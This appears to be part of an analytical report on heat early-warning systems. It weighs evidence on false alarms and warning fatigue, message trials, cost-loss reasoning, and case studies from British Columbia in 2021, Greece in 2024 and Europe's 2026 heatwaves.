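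Respondents also disagreed about what a false alarm was. About 41% described a forecast event that failed to happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning issued without good reason. Others mentioned siren tests or broken equipment, and a few thought there was no such thing as a false alarm. Only 11% of the households the team tried to reach took part, and respondents were older and more often white than the populations of their counties.

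Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find the link with behaviour in a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect*, which surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016. On average, respondents thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. The correlation between the two was almost zero. Neither the true ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had taken action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

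This does not refute the earlier results. Almost everyone in the sample lived in a county with a very high false alarm ratio, and about 30% lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. The comparison between counties with lower and higher ratios is therefore imprecise and could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. People also had to remember what they had done, while Trainor and colleagues called soon after the event.

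If residents do not know their local false-alarm ratio, it is hard to see how the ratio itself could make them ignore warnings. They may react to one or two memorable false alarms, or broadcasters and neighbours may play warnings down. Some other feature of these areas may also explain both the false alarms and the deaths. The tornado evidence for a cry-wolf effect is therefore weaker than it appears from the casualty figures alone.

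Most people say that false alarms do not put them off. In the southeastern survey, 58% of respondents agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% agreed that they would second-guess them. Their main feelings were relief and gratitude. However, they were describing imagined behaviour, and people tend to describe themselves as sensible. False alarms can also cause distress. Nautilus reports that eight false siren alarms in four years left residents of Carnation, Washington, with lingering stress and anxiety.

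Simmons has argued that cutting false alarms is worthwhile even if it means missing some storms or giving less notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Lim and colleagues report that the national false-alarm ratio, hit rate and lead time have all fallen since 2012, as forecasters put more weight on avoiding false alarms. A heat service should be slow to copy this, because it would certainly miss more events in return for an uncertain effect on behaviour.

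### Trials of heat messages

*Health-informed early warning interventions for heat stress adaptation in a warming climate* (2026) compared four ways of delivering the same heat message in Ningbo, in eastern China: the messaging app WeChat, text messages, AI voice calls and public digital displays. The message included a personal risk assessment, symptoms to look for and specific precautions, and it went out when temperatures reached at least 35 °C for three or more days in a row. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which communities start receiving the messages at different times, in random order, and those still waiting serve as a comparison.

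All four channels raised people's scores on a 100-point questionnaire about protective behaviour. The gain was 10.6 points after two to four weeks of messages and 21.3 points after six to eight weeks. Emergency visits for heat were 26% lower than in the periods without messages. WeChat gave the most benefit for its cost, and combining it with AI calls achieved more than the two did separately.

The growing gain is the opposite of what warning fatigue would produce, at least over two months. But the trial covered only five communities, so differences between channels are hard to separate from differences between places. Behaviour scores were self-reported, and the published abstract gives no margin of error for the fall in emergency visits. The messages were also tied to several days of real heat, so few were likely to be false alarms. The trial is therefore evidence that people do not quickly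 tire of accurate warnings.

The timing of a warning may matter more than its wording. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment with real weather events in which people responded more when the warning came closer to the event. The study attributes this to fear of an imminent threat. Warnings that described likely effects did not change behaviour more than warnings that described only the weather. If people respond to heat warnings in the same way, a service should send early forecasts to organisations that need time to prepare, and repeat its public warning the day before the heat.

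### How far the results carry over to heat

Heat differs from frost and tornadoes in ways that mostly make false alarms less damaging. A day that falls short of the heatwave threshold is still hot, whereas a tornado that misses a house does not affect it at all. False-alarm days in San Diego were still much hotter than ordinary days, so someone who had closed the blinds and drunk more water would hardly have felt foolish. These precautions are also easier than evacuating or sheltering, so people can tolerate more false alarms.

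Heat alerts also come in runs of several days. An alert that covers five days and fails on all of them counts as five false alarms in a daily score, but most people would remember it as one. People therefore learn more slowly how reliable the alerts are. Students in the road-salting experiment could receive 56 pieces of advice to salt in one sitting, while a resident who gets two or three heat alerts a year would need about 20 years to receive as many. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how quickly people lose trust. But the British participants remembered early false alarms, so false alarms soon after a new service starts could do lasting harm.

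The harm from heat is hard to see, which has the opposite effect. Everyone can see whether a tornado came, but heat kills indoors and mostly among the very old. Even on American alert days, the rise in deaths was far too small for anyone to notice. A healthy 40-year-old may therefore regard every heat alert as a false alarm, even when the forecast was perfect. A successful warning can also look false, because people don't see the harm it prevented. In the version of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" that Mackie considers the original, there was a wolf each time, but the villagers' noise frightened it off before they saw it.

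PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note that Mackie wrote for University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises warning services to explain afterwards why each false alarm occurred. According to the note, people who understand the reason usually respond to the next warning as before. For heat, the explanation could include how close the temperature came to the threshold and how many extra ambulance calls there were.

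False alarms could still lead people to ignore warnings that call for expensive measures. A hospital manager who has twice cancelled operations for heat that never came remembers the cost clearly, and is closer to the student with the salt budget than to a resident who only has to drink a glass of water.

For cheap measures, the experiments suggest that a service usually gains by warning more often. Suppose half of people initially act on a warning, and the service lowers its threshold, which raises its hit rate from 50% to 80% and its false-alarm ratio from 25% to 58%. If compliance then falls by 8%, as offers did in the British experiment, it drops from 50% to 46%. The share of people protected when heat comes still rises from 25% to 37%. Compliance would have to fall below about 31% before fewer people were protected than under the old threshold, a much larger drop than any of these experiments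 measured.

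## Case reports: what was forecast, when, and what was done

A case report follows one heat wave from the first forecast to the deaths. It can show at which step a usable forecast stopped helping, but not how many lives a warning saved, because there is no record of the same week without the warning.

### The Pacific Northwest, June 2021

From 25 June to 1 July 2021, British Columbia, Washington and Oregon had record heat, which peaked at 49.6 °C. The British Columbia coroner attributed 619 deaths in the province to the heat.

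Shapland, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast attribution reveals enhanced heat mortality from climate change*, reran ECMWF's ensemble forecast from 11, 7 and 3 days before the peak of 28–30 June. They wanted to know how many of the deaths climate change had added, but their runs for the present climate also show what a health service could have known. For each run, they estimated heat deaths in the Vancouver health area from the temperatures of 26–30 June and the past relation between temperature and deaths. The same method gives 16 deaths for the temperatures that occurred. The table shows how many runs gave at least 16 deaths, and its dates assume a peak on 29 June.

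| Forecast started | Days before the peak | Days before the heat began | Runs with at least 16 deaths | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 11 | 7 | 3 of 251 | 1 in 84 (1.2%) |
| 22 June | 7 | 3 | 19 of 51 | 1 in 2.7 (37%) |
| 26 June | 3 | Already hot | About 42 of 51 | 1 in 1.2 (83%) |

The study measures lead time to the peak, but the record temperatures began on 25 June. The seven-day forecast therefore came only three days before the heat started, and the three-day forecast came a day after.

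The estimate of 16 deaths is far below the 117 that the coroner counted in the township of Vancouver. The areas and dates do not match exactly, but much of the gap probably comes from the curve, because no day in its data had an average above 27 °C. This error affects the probabilities less than it affects the estimated deaths, because the team put the observed and forecast temperatures through the same curve. The last column is therefore in effect the chance of heat at least as dangerous as the heat that occurred.

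Under the cost-loss rule, each chance in the table is also the highest cost-loss ratio at which acting made sense. On 18 June the chance was 1.2%, so acting was worthwhile at the ratios estimated for Philadelphia (0.04%) and for Madrid with every death counted at full value (0.07%), but not at those for Madrid with deaths valued by years of life lost (2.4%) or for Adelaide. On 22 June, acting was worthwhile at every ratio in the appraisals except the upper part of Adelaide's range with all costs included (30% to 51%). By 26 June it was worthwhile at all of them, but many measures would have come too late.

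Those ratios come from ordinary heatwaves, and this one was much deadlier. If each life is valued at the $4 million used for Philadelphia, a measure that would have prevented a tenth of the 619 deaths was worth up to $3 million on 18 June and $92 million on 22 June. This assumes that Vancouver's odds held for the whole province; the team found similar odds for Fraser East, a second health area. But nobody knew the toll beforehand, and a planner who relied on a curve that predicted only a seventh of the real deaths would have set the limits at about $0.4 million and $13 million.

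A planner could also have waited before acting. The forecast chance of extreme heat rose from 1.2% on 18 June to 37% on 22 June, though in most cases a chance that low falls to almost nothing. Waiting would have made little difference for any measure that takes three days or less, such as messages or visits. The 18 June forecast mattered only for slower work, such as recalling staff from leave or listing isolated residents.

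Most planners would not have seen that early signal. The study used 251 runs for the longest lead time, but an operational ensemble of the time had 51. If each run has a 1.2% chance of showing such heat, there is a 54% chance that none of the 51 does. If heat like this came once in 100 summers, the chance for any given five days of summer would be about 0.05%. The forecast chance of 1.2% was more than 20 times that, though it still sounds negligible.

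The table gives the chance of heat as extreme as the real event, a threshold nobody could have chosen in advance. The chance of somewhat milder heat that would still have killed many people was higher, so in this respect the table understates the case for acting.

Canada's federal weather service issued heat alerts. *One Year After Heat Dome* (The Tyee, 2022) reports that the coroner's review panel found a lag between those alerts and the response of health authorities and municipalities. Jatinder Baidwan, the coroner's chief medical officer, said in the Prince George Citizen (2022) that the criticism covered "any sort of agency that had anything to do with the response".

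Authorities could have used the lost time to prepare help for the people most at risk. Of those who died, 98% were indoors, 67% were 70 or older and 56% lived alone, according to CTV News' *Coroners' review reveals true death toll of B.C.'s 2021 heat dome* (2022). People like these need a visit or a cooler room, and visits take days to organise. Emergency calls doubled at the peak, Victoria Buzz reports. In 50 of the deaths, paramedics took half an hour or longer to arrive, and in six, callers were told that no ambulance was available. Extra ambulance crews also have to be arranged in advance.

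The B.C. government (2023) reported more than 800 deaths that week, compared with a usual 200. It also counted 1,090 more emergency visits and 728 more hospital admissions for heat-sensitive conditions than expected. The figure of 200 probably covers only deaths reported to the coroner, because four of the province's health areas alone averaged about 180 deaths a week in the summers that Shapland and colleagues studied. The difference of 600 is still consistent with the coroner's count.

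Washington counted 157 deaths and Oregon 107 in the same heat. These totals and British Columbia's can't be used to rank the three responses, because coroners differ in how they attribute deaths to heat and the share of homes with air conditioning varies. British Columbia's response may well have been worse than Washington's, since it counted more deaths in a smaller population.

The panel asked for a provincial heat alert and response system, support for those most at risk, and longer-term measures. According to Daily Hive's *Report asks BC to purchase AC units for people at risk* (2022), the government announced mobile phone alerts but no money for cooling, and encouraged people to buy a thermometer and hang curtains. Phone alerts reach people without waiting for slow agencies, which addresses part of what the panel found, but they do much less for an 80-year-old who lives alone in a hot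 flat and cannot easily leave.

### Greece, June 2024

The Hellenic Red Cross had a plan, a trigger and money in place before the summer. It first activated its heat protocol, an example of forecast-based financing, in June 2024. IFRC's *Simplified Early Action Protocol* (2023) set aside 217,260 Swiss francs over two years for Athens, Thessaloniki and Patras, including 63,900 for action after a warning.

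| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2023 | IFRC approves the protocol |
| 10 May 2024 | The Red Cross and the National Observatory of Athens rehearse an activation |
| 8 June | The observatory warns of dangerous heat on 12 and 13 June; the Red Cross activates the plan and requests the money |
| 10 June | Planned start of work in the cities |
| 12–13 June | Forecast heat |
| 19 June | The money arrives |
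| 21 June | The Red Cross ends its extended work |

The trigger is based on expected deaths, which an algorithm forecasts from the weather forecast and each city's past health data. Level 3 means a forecast rise in deaths of 45%. IFRC's *Simplified Early Action Protocol Activation Report* describes the warning of 8 June as level 3, with a forecast rise well above 45%. The notice published at the time, IFRC's *Simplified Early Action Protocol Activation* (2024), calls it "Danger Level 4". Neither document gives a probability for the warning, so nobody can work out which cost-loss ratios would have justified acting on it.

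The protocol's lead time of five days is right if counted to 13 June, but the first day of forecast heat was four days away. Under the notice, work was to start on the Monday, two days before the heat was forecast to begin. The Red Cross kept to that schedule only because it had already trained its volunteers and bought supplies. The money took 11 days to arrive and, as in Kyrgyzstan a year later, came after the heat was due to begin.

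Staff found the time short even with a rehearsal. They had only a few days for the information campaign, and suppliers could not easily provide items such as nutrition bars with a long shelf life. Changes of officials after municipal elections caused slight delays. The heat also came earlier in June than the organisation expected.

IFRC reports that 147,583 people were assisted, against a target of 2,000. Of these, 103,865 were reached through social media. The total adds up every line in the report, so it includes 377 of the organisation's own staff and volunteers and may count twice anyone who received both water and a leaflet.

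A further 21,486 people were counted as reached directly with information, which is exactly the sum of four figures in the report: 11,421 people who attended training, 2,715 views of online seminars, 2,560 flyers from an event on 5 June, and 4,790 visitors to the water stations. Only the water station visits were clearly part of the activation. The event took place three days before the trigger, and the training was part of the yearly preparations.

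The figures that best reflect the plan's purpose are much smaller. The helpline handled 1,396 calls, nurses and mobile teams reached 558 people at home, first-aid posts dealt with 85 emergencies, and the station in Patras treated 62 people with serious heat problems. Even so, these services to people at risk exceed what many alert systems offer.

The report does not estimate deaths or illness avoided and has no comparison group. Its evidence on results is a survey of knowledge and satisfaction, answered by 319 of an intended 2,000 people. The report records that 100% of health activities took place before the heat arrived, although people must have been treated for heat during it.

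The plan reached too few people for a count of deaths to show whether it worked. If the 558 people visited at home had a 10% chance of dying in an ordinary year, about two of them would die in any two weeks. If heat raised that by half and the visits prevented every extra death, the plan would have saved about one life, which no statistical test could detect. The Red Cross could instead have compared the people it visited with those still on the waiting list, by measuring room temperatures or whether they drank more and knew whom to call. It could also have checked the trigger at almost no cost, by comparing registered deaths in the three cities with the forecast rise of 45%.

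### Europe, summer 2026

*Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) reviews ECMWF's forecasts for London on 26 May and Angers, in western France, on 24 June. In both cases, the ensembles began to show unusual warmth about 15 days ahead, and the signal grew steadily. Five to eight days ahead, ECMWF's AI ensemble gave a stronger signal than its physics-based one.

Forecasts for the second week predicted the timing of the main hot spells in France but missed the break between the heatwaves of May and June. Forecasts for three weeks and beyond missed the early heatwaves. These longer-range forecasts grew warmer as the season went on, perhaps because the soil was drying out, but were little help in identifying which weeks would be hot. This pattern agrees with the hindcasts.

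A signal of warmer-than-normal weather is not a forecast of record heat, and the physics-based model underestimated the peak temperatures right up to the event. ECMWF has investigated this fault several times without finding a clear cause. A service that set its alert level from that model alone could have set it one level too low.

The June heatwave was the deadlier of the two.

| Date | Forecast, warning or outcome |
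|---|---|
| About 9 June | Ensembles start to show unusual warmth in western France for 24 June |
| 17 June | The heatwave begins in France |
| 22 June | The Met Office issues a red warning for 24 and 25 June |
| 24–25 June | France has its two hottest days on record |
| 26 June | 2,935 people die in France in one day |
| 2 July | The heatwave ends in France |

France had also issued a red alert by 24 June (Julien P., *Canicule 2026*, 2026). The national statistics office's death toll for 26 June was the highest for any day since the Covid-19 pandemic (Chauvin, *Canicule 2026*, 2026). Across Europe, official data showed more than 10,000 excess deaths in late June, over 9,000 of them among people aged 65 or older (The Straits Times, *Europe recorded 10,000 excess deaths during late-June heatwave, data show*, 2026).

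Xinhua's *France : 5.764 décès toutes causes en excès durant la canicule de juin* (2026) reports, from the public health agency's figures, that about 56% of France's 5,764 excess deaths fell on three days, 25 to 27 June. The deadliest day came nine days after the heatwave began, so even a warning issued on its first day could have left time to act. Volunteers in Dhaka need five to seven days to draw up household lists, and a French town that started such work on the first hot day could have finished before the deadliest one. Forecasts are also better at predicting whether a heatwave will last than whether one will begin.

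Isolation explains much of the death toll in British Columbia, but it cannot be the whole explanation in France, where deaths rose in hospitals and care homes as well as in private homes. The Paris region had nearly 2,000 excess deaths, an increase of 81%.

ECMWF's case page on the May heatwave dates the first signal to about 12 days ahead. England issued a yellow alert about a week later, two days before it took effect and outside the normal alert season. Barnes and colleagues estimate 1,508 heat deaths in their 854 cities between 21 and 31 May. A heat plan that is active, staffed and funded only from June to August can do little during a heatwave in May.

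Outside experts have mostly blamed poor preparation. *Mass Heat Wave Deaths in Europe Show Climate Extremes Are Outpacing Adaptation* (Berwyn, 2026) reports their warning that preparedness is lagging behind the heat. *Fossil-Fueled Warming Drives Surge in European Heat Deaths* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that scientists have also urged governments to expand targeted help for vulnerable people. These judgements are plausible but general. Identifying which step failed requires examining individual deaths and comparing alerts with responses, as the panel in British Columbia did. France's public health agency promised a full evaluation after the summer's surveillance ended.

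The forecasts were probably not the weakest step. They had the timing roughly right two weeks ahead, and the British red warning met WHO's suggestion of 24 to 48 hours' notice. The death counts are broadly in line with the temperature–mortality curves for 2000–2019. If heat plans had become much more effective since then, the counts should have been lower. This comparison is indirect evidence, because the curves already include some benefit from earlier plans, and record heat may kill more people than the curves predict.

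### What choosing disasters hides

British Columbia and Europe are on this list because many people died there, and choosing cases by their death toll distorts what they can teach about forecasts. On 22 June 2021, the forecast chance of such heat in British Columbia was 37%. Of 100 forecasts like that one, about 37 would be followed by disaster. A reader of the 37 inquiries would find a clear signal a week before every disaster and conclude that officials should always act on it. The other 63 forecasts would have no inquiry. On 18 June the chance was 1.2%, and about 83 of every 84 forecasts like that would not be followed by the heat.

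In conference slides on the same May heatwave, Magnusson (2026) explains why false alarms are harder to collect than hits and misses. Evaluators can find hits and misses by looking at what happened, but to count false alarms they must first choose a temperature threshold and, for an ensemble, a probability threshold. Without a probability threshold, a forecast that gave a 37% chance of an event that did not occur cannot be classified.

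Case reports are usually written after many people have died, and this selection makes officials look worse than they may have been. Agencies that respond slowly to an alert may have had several earlier false alarms, which a report on a single disaster leaves out. The selection also hides successes. If a city receives the same forecast, visits its isolated residents and has few deaths, no coroner appoints a panel to investigate.

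The Greek case was selected more fairly, because IFRC wrote its report in response to the trigger and would presumably have done so even if the heat had not come. A collection of every activation would therefore include false alarms, but it would omit heatwaves that did not set off a trigger. A service needs records of both to judge a forecast. The simplest way to get them is to log every forecast above some low probability, say 5%, along with what the service did and the temperature that followed.

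Disasters also draw attention away from the heat deaths that accumulate over a summer. Barnes and colleagues estimate 129 heat deaths per million people in northern Europe in 2026 and 380 per million in southern Europe. In the north only the most extreme heat brought high death rates, while in the south dangerous temperatures lasted from mid-June onwards. A planner in Milan or Athens who studied only the late-June disaster would prepare for a single extreme event rather than a long period of dangerous heat.

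### El Niño: a warning months ahead

On 23 September 2026 the research organisation Climate Impact Lab published a warning with a far longer lead time. Its report, *451,000 at Risk* (2026), projects that the current El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures across much of the world, will cause 451,000 more heat deaths between June 2026 and February 2027 than would occur in a normal year. The team combined seasonal forecasts with the relationships between temperature and deaths in 24,378 regions.

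Much of that period had already passed. The projection for the six months from September is 239,000 deaths. The headline of The Irish Times' *Additional heat from El Niño projected to cause 450,000 deaths* (2026) assigned the whole total to the "next six months", which makes the number of deaths that could still be prevented look nearly twice as large.

| Country | Extra heat deaths, September–February | Of which December–February |
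|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 31,400 | 15,400 |
| Indonesia | 19,300 | 10,400 |
| India | 15,800 | 7,400 |
| Brazil | 13,300 | 8,000 |

For the deaths from December onwards, the warning came about ten weeks ahead. That is long enough for even the slowest measures, such as buying relief stock. Agencies can also sign supplier contracts, train volunteers, list isolated households and decide which countries get emergency funds first. Most of this remains useful if the season turns out milder, because the stock can be stored and the lists used the next summer.

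A city cannot use a seasonal projection to decide when to open a cooling centre, send a text message or cancel operations, because the projection contains no dates. Climate Impact Lab includes heat warnings, cooling centres and hydration stations among the actions that could help, but a city still needs a short-range forecast to know when to start them. The projection's longer lead time can only ensure that staff and water are ready when that forecast comes.

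The projection can also change how much a short-range warning is worth. It implies 44% more extremely hot days than normal. The invented service has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, in a climate where extreme heat normally comes on 0.5% of days. The increase would raise that base rate to 0.72%, and the chance of heat after a warning from 7.4% to 10.4%. A manager with a cost-loss ratio of 10%, who would normally do better to ignore the warnings, would do slightly better to follow them this season. The average increase will not apply everywhere, so a planner would need the local figure.

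Climate Impact Lab projects 239,000 deaths, plus or minus 11,000. That margin, under 5%, seems too narrow for a projection that combines a seasonal temperature forecast with mortality curves from places with few death records. The projection places 66,800 of the deaths in the Sahel, where many deaths go unregistered, so it may never be possible to check the result against a count.

Targeted action could save tens of thousands of lives, according to the paper. If every affected country cut heat deaths by the 15% that Urban and colleagues found for European plans, about 36,000 lives would be saved. But European governments built those plans over years, with health services and weather networks that much of the Sahel lacks, and a season's notice cannot replace them.

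Funding is the other obstacle, as it was before the Somali famine of 2011. The El Niño projection covers specific countries and months, but there is no agreed threshold at which a funder must pay. The Greek plan had such a threshold, for three cities and a few days of heat, but the money still arrived late.
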